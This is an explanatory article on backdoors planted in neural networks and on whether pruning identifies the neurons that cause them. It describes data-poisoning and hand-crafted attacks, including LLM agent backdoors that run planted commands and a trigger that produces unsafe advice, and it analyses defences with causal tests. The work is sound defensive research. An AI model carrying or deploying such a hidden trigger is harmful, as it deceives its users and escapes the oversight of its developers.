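# Removing Backdoors from Neural Networks by Pruning: Does It Show Which Neurons Cause Them?

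## Backdoors and the idea of cutting out the responsible neurons

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The network works as its users expect on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. The term comes from computer security, where a backdoor is hidden code that lets an intruder in, for example when they type a secret password. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compares the trigger to such a password. Some defences try to find the neurons responsible for the behaviour and cut them out or retrain them.

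The usual example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to recognise American traffic signs. Some of the training pictures showed stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and were labelled "speed limit". The network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean pictures, against 90.0% for a network trained without the poisoned pictures, but it labelled stop signs with the yellow square "speed limit" 90.3% of the time. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

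Two measurements describe such a network. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered test inputs that it classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the attacker's chosen answer. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\big[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\big],$$

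where $f$ is the network, $T$ adds the trigger to an input $x$, and $y$ is the input's true label. The condition after the bar is easy to overlook. The survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, leaves it out, and on a test set with ten equally common classes a perfectly clean network would then score about 10%, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class anyway. Some attackers want any wrong answer and have no target. For them Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, use one minus the ratio of triggered to clean accuracy.

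Evaluating a defence requires both the attack success rate and clean accuracy, since a wrecked network also stops responding to the trigger. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 48% of those at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences reported clean accuracy.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer holds many neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before it, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. The number that comes out is its activation. For a whole layer $i$,

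$$a_i = \phi(w_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ are the weights, $b_i$ the biases and $a_i$ the activations. The most common choice of $\phi$ in this literature is ReLU, which outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise leaves the input alone. With ReLU, talk of "silent" neurons is fairly literal: when the weighted sum comes out negative, the neuron passes exactly zero to the next layer. Liu and colleagues call a neuron with zero output dormant. In practice the term also covers neurons whose activation on clean inputs merely stays close to zero.

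Most of the experiments use convolutional networks, the standard design for images. In these networks, a small block of weights called a filter slides over the picture and produces a map with one response for each position. That map is a channel, and "neuron" in this work usually means a whole channel. Pruning a neuron means disabling it, usually by setting its weights or its output to zero, so that a convolutional layer loses one output channel. Fine-tuning trains a finished network further on a small dataset, which removes nothing but may shift every weight a little.

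### How a backdoor gets in

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds altered examples to the training set. In BadNets, the attacker stamps the trigger on some images and changes their labels to the target. The simplest rule that fits those images is that the trigger means the target label, and the network learns it. Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor in face-recognition networks with only about 50 altered images in a training set of some 600,000, and the ASR was above 90%. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a standard benchmark that tests 16 defences against 12 attacks, covers poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%.

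A person can spot this kind of poison because the labels are wrong. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, ran it over a training set with 100 poisoned images among 50,000, and looked at the images where its error was largest. The 300 or so with the largest error included about 20 of the poisoned images, which were visibly mislabelled. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by putting the trigger only on images that really do belong to the target class. Adding the trigger alone barely works. Even at 25% poisoning, only one class exceeded 50% ASR, because a network can learn to recognise a bird, for example, without using the trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore distorted the images first, just enough to make the trigger easier to learn from than the bird.

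An attacker who runs the training can tamper with the training code and objective as well as the data. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a victim who has a clean dataset but too little computing power, and so hands the training to a third party, who returns a compromised model. An attacker can also add a backdoor after training. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, edited the weights of trained image classifiers directly, with no poisoned data, and reached an ASR of at least 96% with an accuracy loss of about 3%.

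A handful of attacks return again and again in the evidence. Most of them start from an image $x$, a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m,$$

with $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

- BadNets uses a small fixed patch in a fixed place (the mask is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere) and false labels.
- Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a pattern faintly into the image, so the mask is small but spread wide.
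- WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, introduced, adds no pattern and instead bends the whole image very slightly. People who inspected images for tampering misjudged 28% of them, against less than 8% for the older attacks in the same test.
- The input-aware attack, from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, has a second network generate a separate trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image generally fails on another.
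- The label-consistent attack is the clean-label method of Turner and colleagues, with a 3×3 pattern in the corner of correctly labelled images.

WaNet and the input-aware attack both exceed 99% ASR on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with clean accuracy above 94%. Defenders test against them far too rarely. Abad and colleagues found that BadNets and Blend, both from 2017, were the most common attacks in defence papers, that clean-label attacks were largely missing, and that over 73% of defences relied on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits. Papers claiming that pruning removes backdoors have therefore usually shown this for a visible patch on small images.

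### What the defender has, and lacks

Pruning is a post-training defence, meaning the defender receives a finished network without having seen its training. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed are of this type. The defender can read and change the weights, run the network on any input, and use a small set of clean examples, typically 1 to 5% of the size of the training set. Nguyen and Tran gave one of the defences they attacked 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, which is 5%. *Trap and Replace* (2022), a defence that works during training, still succeeded with 2.5%.

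The defender does not know what the trigger looks like, or whether there is one, and so cannot measure the network's ASR or tell when they have pruned enough. They also cannot see directly which neurons respond to the trigger. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, point out that existing methods estimate these responses from clean data, and that the estimates often agree poorly with the actual responses. Work on language models also assumes that the defender does not know the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) assumes the defender has the model's parameters but not the training data or the exact form of the trigger, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) assumes much the same in its post-training setting.

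Researchers who evaluate a defence have the trigger because they planted the backdoor themselves, so they can check the defender's guess about which neurons matter. Most knowledge about the causes of backdoors comes from such checks.

### The observation behind pruning

The idea that a backdoor lives in particular neurons goes back to *BadNets*. Gu and colleagues first looked inside a small digit classifier and saw that some filters in its first layer seemed dedicated to recognising the trigger. The traffic-sign network showed no such filters in its first layer. But when they averaged the activations of its last convolutional layer over clean images, did the same over triggered ones, and subtracted, three groups of neurons stood out. These neurons, they wrote, fired "if and only if" the trigger was present, while the trigger left all the others unaffected. (Averages cannot quite carry that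 claim, since a neuron that is quiet on average may still fire on some clean images.)

They also intervened on these neurons to strengthen the attack, so that it would do more damage after a user retrained the American network on Swedish signs. Before the retraining, they multiplied the input weights of the three groups of neurons by a factor $k$. The Swedish network classified 61.6% of triggered images correctly at $k=1$, 45.1% at $k=20$, and 30.8% at $k=100$. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3% and then 59.4%. The neurons evidently had some influence on the fault and were not just a by-product of it. The loss of clean accuracy suggests that they did not serve the backdoor alone, or at least that amplifying them so much interfered with other processing.

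The following year, Liu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on *BadNets*, proposed an explanation and a defence based on it. They argued that a backdoored network must have had spare learning capacity, because it does its normal job as well as a clean network while also responding to the trigger. The attack takes over neurons that clean inputs leave unused. They found the same pattern in a face-recognition and a speech-recognition network. If the backdoor is in these neurons, a defender can find them without the trigger, by running clean inputs and noting which neurons stay inactive, and can remove them with little loss of accuracy. Earlier work on pruning networks to reduce computation had already found that a large fraction of neurons could be removed this way. The resulting defence, fine-pruning, removes the inactive neurons and then fine-tunes the remaining network. It is still among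 the most common baselines in the field.

Even if a network has spare capacity, training could still spread the backdoor over neurons that already do ordinary work. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports a case that looks like this. It tests clean-label poison on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. Pruning the quietest neurons until clean accuracy had dropped four points left the attack success rate unchanged in three of the settings. In the others it lowered the rate by at most 0.28 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and the largest drops were mostly noise. The paper's explanation is that the network had to learn the trigger with the same neurons that clean samples use, so no dormant neuron encoded it.

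When the attacker writes the weights by hand, however, the idea that a backdoor occupies spare capacity can be true by construction. Hong and colleagues built their backdoors from neurons that would otherwise go unused. Such neurons were plentiful, since silencing any one of about 90% of a convolutional network's filters lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, did something similar to language models that operate as agents, running commands on a user's machine. They changed fewer than ten dormant neurons, and in one model the planted command then appeared in at least 98.8% of triggered test runs. In these cases the neurons that carry the backdoor are known because somebody chose them. But Zeng and colleagues note that dormancy only makes the neurons candidates for pruning, and does not establish that a given pruning rule would remove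 the behaviour.

### From suspicion to cause

Localization means finding the parts of a system that are responsible for a fault. The idea comes from software debugging, where a programmer runs a faulty program on many tests and records how often each line of code runs in failed tests and in passed tests. Lines that run mostly in failed tests are ranked as the most suspicious. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applies this method to neural networks. It counts a neuron as having run when its activation exceeds a threshold, and a test as failed when the network answers wrongly. The neurons most closely associated with wrong answers are the suspected neurons.

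Such a list contains associations. In software this does little harm, because the programmer can read the suspicious line and check whether it contains a bug. Nobody can check a neuron by reading its weights in that way. The choice of formula also affects the list. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares three scoring formulas from software testing and finds that one of them flags a distinct set of neurons, particularly in convolutional networks. When the lists differ, they cannot all correctly identify the full set of responsible neurons.

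Papers often use stronger language than this supports. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (2022) calls some neurons "guilty" and reports that adjusting their weights reduced the ASR from over 98% to under 1%. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) narrows a backdoor in an image classifier down to one filter, and then to a single weight as a candidate for repair, but it does this by comparing the attacked network with its clean original, which a real defender would rarely have.

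Pruning makes the claim testable because it removes neurons according to their ranking. If the behaviour survives the removal of the suspected neurons, they were not necessary for it, and the claim that they were the cause fails in its plain form. If the behaviour disappears, the claim has passed a test, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether removing other neurons would have had the same effect and whether the behaviour stays gone. *ToxScreen* (2026) prunes language models to test whether their backdoors have a location at all, and finds that the answer varies between backdoors.

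## What would show that a neuron causes the backdoor

A neuron can respond to the trigger every time and still contribute nothing to the backdoor. Philosophers illustrate this with a barometer. Its reading drops before a storm because low air pressure causes both, but setting the dial by hand does not change the weather. Comparing activations on clean and triggered images, as Gu and colleagues did, shows which neurons respond to the trigger, but not which ones cause the backdoor. To learn whether a neuron carries the trigger's effect to the output, researchers have to set its value themselves and see how the network's behaviour changes. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) call a unit that recognises the trigger a "detector" and reserve "causal handle" for one that changes the behaviour when someone manipulates it.

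Trained networks can also encode information without using it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined networks that process strings of brackets. A simple read-out recovered the nesting depth from the activations with a correlation of about 0.67, but erasing that information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task.

### Intervening on a neuron

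Such experiments rely on what philosophers call an interventionist account of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a "surgical" change to X. James Woodward, one of the account's main proponents, gives four conditions for an intervention. It must determine X by itself, overriding whatever normally determines X. It must affect Y only through X. It must not be caused by anything that affects Y by a route that bypasses X. And it must leave Y's other causes unchanged, except those that lie between X and Y.

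Neural networks suit this account well because a researcher can overwrite one number in the middle of a computation and leave everything else as it was. Pruning a neuron and measuring the ASR straight away comes close to meeting all four conditions. Pruning followed by fine-tuning does not, because fine-tuning also changes the weights of the remaining neurons, which may itself lower the ASR. The encyclopedia entry describes a drug trial with the same flaw, in which the drug does nothing but patients who take it recover more often because of a placebo effect.

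Pruning also sets the neuron's output to zero. Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers generally consider this principled only if zero is the neuron's default value. Zero is the default for a dormant neuron, so pruning puts it in the state it would have had without the trigger. A busy neuron may never output zero on a real image, so pruning it can give the rest of the network inputs unlike any it received in training. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* ranks neurons by their average causal effect, which is the expected output with the neuron forced to one value minus the expected output with it forced to another.

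### A small network in three versions

A network small enough to check by hand makes the difficulties concrete. It has two inputs. The number $c$ is 2 for images of the target class and 1 for all others, and $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. The network computes a score $s$ and answers "target" when $s$ is above 0. Here are three ways to build it:

$$\text{A:}\quad s = \mathrm{ReLU}(c) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - 1.5$$

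$$\text{B:}\quad s = \mathrm{ReLU}(c+t) + 0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-0.9) - 1.5$$

$$\text{C:}\quad s = \mathrm{ReLU}(c) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - 1.5$$

All three networks classify clean images perfectly and label any image that carries the trigger as "target", but pruning a neuron affects them differently.

| Version | Neurons cut | Clean, target class | Clean, other class | Triggered, other class |
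|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| A | trigger neuron | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | none | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.51 |
| B | trigger-only neuron, ReLU(t − 0.9) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| B | shared neuron, ReLU(c + t) | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.49 |
| C | one trigger neuron | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| C | both trigger neurons | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Version A is the network Liu and colleagues had in mind when they proposed pruning. One neuron is inactive on clean images, and pruning it removes the backdoor without reducing clean accuracy.

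In version B the trigger-only neuron looks just as suspicious, because it outputs 0 on every clean image and 0.1 on every triggered one. Ranking neurons by how exclusively they respond to the trigger would put it first, yet cutting it only moves the score from 0.51 to 0.50. The backdoor depends almost entirely on the shared neuron, which also recognises the target class. The shared neuron outputs 2 both on triggered images of other classes and on clean images of the target class. Cutting it removes the backdoor, but the network then never classifies any image as the target class.

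Li, Yu and Yi (2024), in *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, found neurons that serve both the ordinary task and the backdoor in a backdoored ResNet-18, a common image classifier. They removed one neuron (a filter) at a time and measured the change in two losses (the errors that training minimises), one for clean images and one for triggered images with the attacker's label. Removing some of the filters raised both losses.

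In version C, cutting either copy of the trigger neuron alone leaves the answer unchanged. An experimenter who tests neurons one at a time will conclude that neither copy matters, although together they make up the whole backdoor.

### Four tests

The necessity test cuts the suspected neurons and measures whether the ASR falls. It guards against mistaking a correlate for a cause, and version B's trigger-only neuron correctly fails it. But the test can also be wrong in both directions. Each trigger neuron in version C fails when cut alone, while version B's shared neuron passes even though most of its function is unrelated to the backdoor.

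The sufficiency test starts with a clean image instead. The experimenter sets the suspected neuron to the value it has when the trigger is present and checks whether the network gives the attacker's answer. In version A, this raises the score of a non-target image from −0.5 to 2.5. In version B, setting the trigger-only neuron to its triggered value of 0.1 raises the score only to −0.49. This test helps avoid blaming a neuron that the backdoor needs only because the whole network needs it to give sensible answers for any image.

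The injected value has to be realistic. Forcing version B's trigger-only neuron to 10, a hundred times its natural output, raises the score to 0.5 and makes the network answer "target". Gu and colleagues' amplification experiment, which used factors of up to 100, is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

The two tests often disagree. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, ran both on feature directions in language models instead of on single neurons. A feature direction is a pattern of activity, usually spread over many neurons, that carries one piece of information. One of their backdoors produces unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country. Suppressing one feature lowered its ASR by 81%, but amplifying that feature on clean prompts never produced the behaviour. Suppressing another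 feature lowered the ASR by only 14%, but amplifying it produced the behaviour on 78% of clean prompts.

To test specificity, the experimenter prunes an equal number of similar neurons and checks that the backdoor survives. Without this control, any sufficiently large damage to the network could be mistaken for precise removal of the backdoor. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), which looks for the neurons behind an audio model's judgements about cognitive impairment, compared every suspected set with 20 random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer. For the eight sets with the largest effects, it added 20 more that also matched how often and how strongly the suspected neurons fired. A backdoor study needs equally careful matching. For example, if the suspected neurons are dormant, random controls will mostly be active neurons, so the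 fair comparison is with other dormant neurons.

"Specificity" has a slightly wider meaning in philosophy. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, connects it with how close a relation comes to the ideal of one cause for one effect. Control cuts check only whether other neurons have the same effect, while clean accuracy bears on whether the suspected neurons have other effects.

Woodward also discusses stability, which is whether a causal relation continues to hold when background conditions change. The corresponding test for a cleaned model is durability. The experimenter trains the model a little further, or shows it a few triggered examples, and measures whether the backdoor comes back. This helps distinguish a mechanism that has been removed from one that has only been blocked. Suppose a defender disables version A's trigger neuron by changing its outgoing weight from 3 to 0. The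 neuron still detects the trigger, so the backdoor works again if later training raises that weight just above 0.5. If the backdoor returns even when the defender holds the pruned neurons at zero throughout, something outside them must have helped to bring it back.

A clean network can also learn a backdoor, so a backdoor's return after pruning is informative only if it takes less training, or fewer examples, than planting the same backdoor in a clean network.

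### When one neuron is enough but there are two

Version C is an example of an old problem that philosophers call overdetermination. Courts use a "but-for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a forest fire for which this test fails. An arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned the forest. Neither passes the test, even though the fire had causes.

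Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* analyzes such cases using structural equations, a list of variables with a rule for how each depends on the others. A neural network already has this form. Their 2001 and 2005 definitions allow us to change other variables, within limits, before applying the but-for test. In version C, that means cutting one trigger neuron and then testing the other. The second cut lowers the score from 2.5 to −0.5, so the second neuron passes the test, and by symmetry each neuron counts as a cause.

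Halpern's 2015 definition is stricter because it lets the investigator hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. With one trigger neuron held at its actual output of 1, cutting the other does not change the answer, so neither is a cause by itself. The pair is the cause, and each neuron is part of it. The definitions differ on what to call a single trigger neuron, but under all of them an experimenter has to cut both to see the effect.

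All the versions also require that a cause contain nothing superfluous. Otherwise, as Halpern remarks, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping it and sneezing would also count as a cause. If a defence ends the backdoor by silencing a third of a layer, the silenced neurons contain a cause, but perhaps also many neurons that are superfluous.

Sometimes a backup acts only when the main cause fails, which philosophers call preemption. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied an example in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads (units that move information between words) help the model produce "Mary". The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" is 2.57 on its internal scale, and cutting all three heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight other heads take over. To check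 that this was specific to those three heads, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random triples and kept 16 that did similar damage, but cutting those did not reveal the backups.

They also proved that, until someone removes the main units, a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant unit in its activation, its derivative and the effect of cutting it alone. This complicates pruning, which relies on telling dormant neurons apart.

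Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups become active when a neuron is removed. In four language models that judged whether statements were true, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect. When the researchers gradually reduced the signal from these neurons, 52 of 81 downstream units behaved as counterweights, which had pushed against the signal all along and pushed less as it weakened. On either explanation, the damage from removing one neuron understates how much it was contributing.

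Mueller argues that redundancy is common in neural networks, so cutting units one at a time systematically misses causes. But he concedes that redundant units usually add their effects, so cutting any one of them makes a measurable difference, and that nobody had yet shown truly simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Version C partly supports this concession. Cutting one trigger neuron lowers the score from 5.5 to 2.5, but the ASR does not change because it depends only on the answer, which stays the same. If the network capped the two neurons' combined output at 1 before multiplying it by 3, the score would not change either.

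Cutting every combination is infeasible, since a layer of 512 channels already has 130,816 pairs. Adding up the results of single cuts doesn't work either, because the effect of pruning several filters is nonlinear, as Li and colleagues point out. Mueller recommends injecting activations as well as removing them. In version C, setting either trigger neuron to 1 on a clean image yields "target", so the sufficiency test finds both neurons, which the necessity test missed.

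A neuron can also be necessary for the backdoor without being sufficient. If the two trigger neurons had weights of 0.3 instead of 3, a triggered image would score 0.1. Cutting either neuron would end the backdoor, but activating either one alone on a clean image would do nothing. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a general form of this. Corrupting parts of a working network recovers all the parts that must act together, but can miss alternatives, meaning parts that are each enough on their own. Restoring parts of a corrupted network recovers all the alternatives, but can miss parts that must act together.

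### What a low attack success rate shows

The usual evidence for a pruning defence is a low attack success rate (ASR) after pruning, and *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* defines a backdoor-free network as one whose ASR is below a chosen threshold. A low ASR shows only that something in the pruned set was necessary for the backdoor. Nobody has activated the neurons on clean images, pruned a matched control set or tried to bring the backdoor back, so we don't know whether the neurons are sufficient to cause it, whether the effect is specific to them or whether the removal lasts.

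Even the finding about necessity applies only to the trigger the experimenter tested. Suppose version A also had a neuron that adds $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$ to the score, which is zero at the normal trigger strength of $t=1$. After the defender prunes the original trigger neuron, the normal trigger scores −0.5 and the ASR is zero, but a trigger 1.5 times as strong scores 1.0 and succeeds.

The damage in version B may not show up in overall clean accuracy. In a task with 100 equally common classes, a network that never answers "target" loses only about one point of accuracy. Li and colleagues report that the strongest pruning methods they compared with theirs often reduce clean accuracy by more than two points. Measuring accuracy on the target class separately would reveal the loss.

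### Whether the cause has to be a set of neurons

Halpern and Pearl hold that a causal claim is true only relative to a model, and that two closely related models can give opposite verdicts. The choice of neurons as the variables is therefore open to challenge. Version A has a twin that makes the point:

$$s = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c+t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c-t) - 1.5.$$

This network gives the same score as version A on every input, yet neither of its neurons is a trigger neuron. Pruning ReLU(c + t) makes it never answer "target", and pruning ReLU(c − t) makes it always do so. No choice of neurons to prune will remove the backdoor and keep the classifier. But the two neurons have equal outputs on clean images and differ only when the trigger is present. If the defender replaces both outputs with their average, the score becomes $c - 1.5$, which removes the backdoor and leaves the clean task intact.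 The cause here is a direction in the space of activations, like the feature directions that Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed and amplified.

In other cases, a backdoor may be best described as a path through the network. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced a harmless backdoor that makes a model switch from English to French when its input contains a nine-token Latin phrase. In the middle layers, the signal travels through a part of the activation space that the model does not use for ordinary language, so a defender who looks for signs of French in those layers will not find it. Antoun and colleagues, working on the same family of models, describe the route from the attention heads that assemble the phrase, through the middle layers, to a final layer that turns the signal into French words. The whole route passes through the position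 of the trigger's last token. Corrupting that whole bottleneck can stop the backdoor, but it can also damage normal abilities, which is version B's problem on a larger scale.

The poisoned data are also a cause, but of a different effect. Halpern separates claims about particular events from general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". A trigger neuron may explain why the network misread one photograph of a stop sign, while the poisoned images explain why the network has such a neuron. The two explanations are compatible, and each has its own experiment. Training the same network without the poisoned images tests the second. Poisoned data cannot explain every backdoor, since Hong and colleagues planted theirs without any.

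Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed the shared feature directions while the model trained, and the resulting backdoors were much weaker. The poisoned examples evidently worked at least partly through those directions. They may also change other parts of a network, and pruning one set of neurons would not undo those changes.

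## Observation: which neurons stand out, and how defenders find them

A defender cannot see which neurons respond to the trigger, so every pruning defence needs a scoring rule, a formula that gives each neuron a number based on what the defender can measure. The rules make different assumptions about backdoor neurons, for example that they activate weakly on clean images, are sensitive to perturbation, or have unusually large weights.

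### Trigger-activated change

The standard measure of a neuron's response to the trigger comes from Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. They put a BadNets backdoor into a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, ran test images through it with and without the trigger, and computed for each channel $k$

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|F_k(x)-F_k(T(x))\big\|_2 .$$

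Here $F_k(x)$ is the map that the channel produces for image $x$, $T$ adds the trigger, and the double bars give the size of the difference. TAC stands for trigger-activated change. Zheng and colleagues meant it for studying backdoors, since a defender without the trigger cannot compute it. Later work also uses TAC as ground truth for testing scoring rules, by ranking the neurons by TAC and checking how many of the top ones a rule finds.

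Iwahana and colleagues define TAC slightly differently, as the average of $F_k(T(x))-F_k(x)$ with its sign kept. Suppose the trigger raises a neuron's output by 1 on half of the images and lowers it by 1 on the other half. Its TAC is 1 under the original formula and 0 under the signed one. The signed version also distinguishes neurons that the trigger excites from those it silences, which matters a lot for pruning.

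Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, plotted the TAC of 512 neurons in the last stage of a ResNet-18, just before the classification layer, for benign models and for models backdoored by a range of attacks. The benign models serve as a control, because a clean network also reacts to a patch on an image. The values were substantially higher in the backdoored models. For the established attacks, a small number of neurons had values far above the rest, but this was not true of Grond, which Xu and colleagues designed to avoid such outliers. Gu and colleagues had seen a few groups of neurons stand out in one traffic-sign network when the trigger was present, and this pattern therefore seems to be common among standard attacks on image classifiers.

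### Scoring neurons by their activations

Fine-pruning, which looks for neurons that clean images leave unused, has the simplest rule. The defender computes each neuron's mean activation over $n$ clean images

$$\bar a_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_k(x_i),$$

and prunes from the lowest value upwards. Iwahana and colleagues, who reimplemented it for comparison, removed 20% of the neurons. The rule says nothing about what a quiet neuron would do if something did activate it. It may detect the trigger, or a rare but legitimate feature, or nothing at all.

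A mean also discards most of the information in a distribution. *Preactivation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), by the same four researchers who introduced TAC, examines the full distribution of a neuron's weighted sum before the non-linear function. In a backdoor neuron, these values form two groups with clearly different statistics, one from clean images and one from poisoned images. One of the paper's two detection strategies uses differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A bell curve has the highest possible entropy for a given variance, so a distribution with two humps and the same variance has lower entropy. This signal appears only if some of the images carry the trigger, so a defender with only clean data cannot use it.

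### Scoring neurons by how easily they are disturbed

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, disturb the neurons instead of just watching them. Their method, usually shortened to ANP, multiplies a neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1, so that its output becomes

$$h_k = \phi\big((1+\delta_k)\,w_k^{\top}h_{\text{prev}} + (1+\xi_k)\,b_k\big),$$

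where $h_{\text{prev}}$ holds the outputs of the previous layer and neither $\delta_k$ nor $\xi_k$ may exceed a budget $\epsilon$ in size. Wu and Wang then search for the perturbations, over all neurons at once, that raise the classification error on clean images the most.

They ran this search on three ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, one benign, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with the input-aware backdoor. At every budget, the backdoored models made more errors than the benign one. Most of the backdoored models' errors fell on the attacker's target class, even though no image carried a trigger, while the benign model's errors fell on a class that nobody had targeted. This is a rough sufficiency test for the network as a whole, since disturbing the neurons produces the backdoor's behaviour on clean images. It does not identify which neurons are responsible, because the search disturbs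 all of them together.

To get to individual neurons, ANP gives each one a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m\odot w,\,b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss on the clean images. The first term is the loss of the masked network, the second is its loss under the worst perturbation within the budget, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. All masks start at 1. For each small batch of images, the algorithm draws a random perturbation, moves it one step in the direction that increases the loss, and then adjusts the masks to lower the whole expression. A neuron's mask falls if keeping the neuron makes the network sensitive to perturbations and removing it reduces accuracy only slightly.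 At the end, the defender prunes every neuron whose mask is below a chosen threshold. A ResNet-18 has only 4,810 such masks, compared with about 11 million weights, so 500 clean images are enough to fit them.

Wu and Wang argue that a backdoor neuron is almost silent on clean images, and that slightly increasing its weights or bias can activate it. This holds for a quiet neuron that is close to firing, but not for one that is completely off. In version A of the small network, the trigger neuron is $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$, and $t$ is 0 on a clean image. Multiplying 0 by any factor gives 0, so the neuron stays off, its mask stays at 1, and ANP misses it. A network trained on real images probably has few neurons this cleanly separated, but an attacker who writes the weights by hand could make one.

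The threshold is also hard to choose. When Iwahana and colleagues reran ANP, they set it to 0.2 on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 classes) and 0.001 on TinyImageNet (200 classes). A defender who cannot measure the ASR has no obvious way to tell which value suits their network.

### Scoring neurons by their weights alone

Channel Lipschitzness based pruning (CLP), the defence Zheng and colleagues proposed alongside TAC, needs no images. It uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the change in a function's output to the change in its input. A trigger is usually a small change to the image that has to produce a large change in the network, so Zheng and colleagues expect the channels that detect it to have unusually high Lipschitz constants.

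Computing the exact constant of a channel is impractical, but there is an upper bound. For channel $k$ in layer $l$,

$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\mathrm{Lip}} \;\le\; \|w_k^{(l)}\|\,\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big),$$

where $w_k^{(l)}$ are the channel's own incoming weights and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the spectral norm of an earlier layer, the most by which its weights can stretch any input. The product is the same for all channels in a layer, so to compare them it is enough to compare the norms $\sigma_k$ of their own weights. (For a convolutional filter, Zheng and colleagues rearrange the weights into a matrix and take its spectral norm as an approximation. They also merge each filter with the batch normalization that follows it, a step that rescales the channel's output.) CLP then prunes channel $k$ if

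$$\sigma_k > \mu + u\cdot \mathrm{sd},$$

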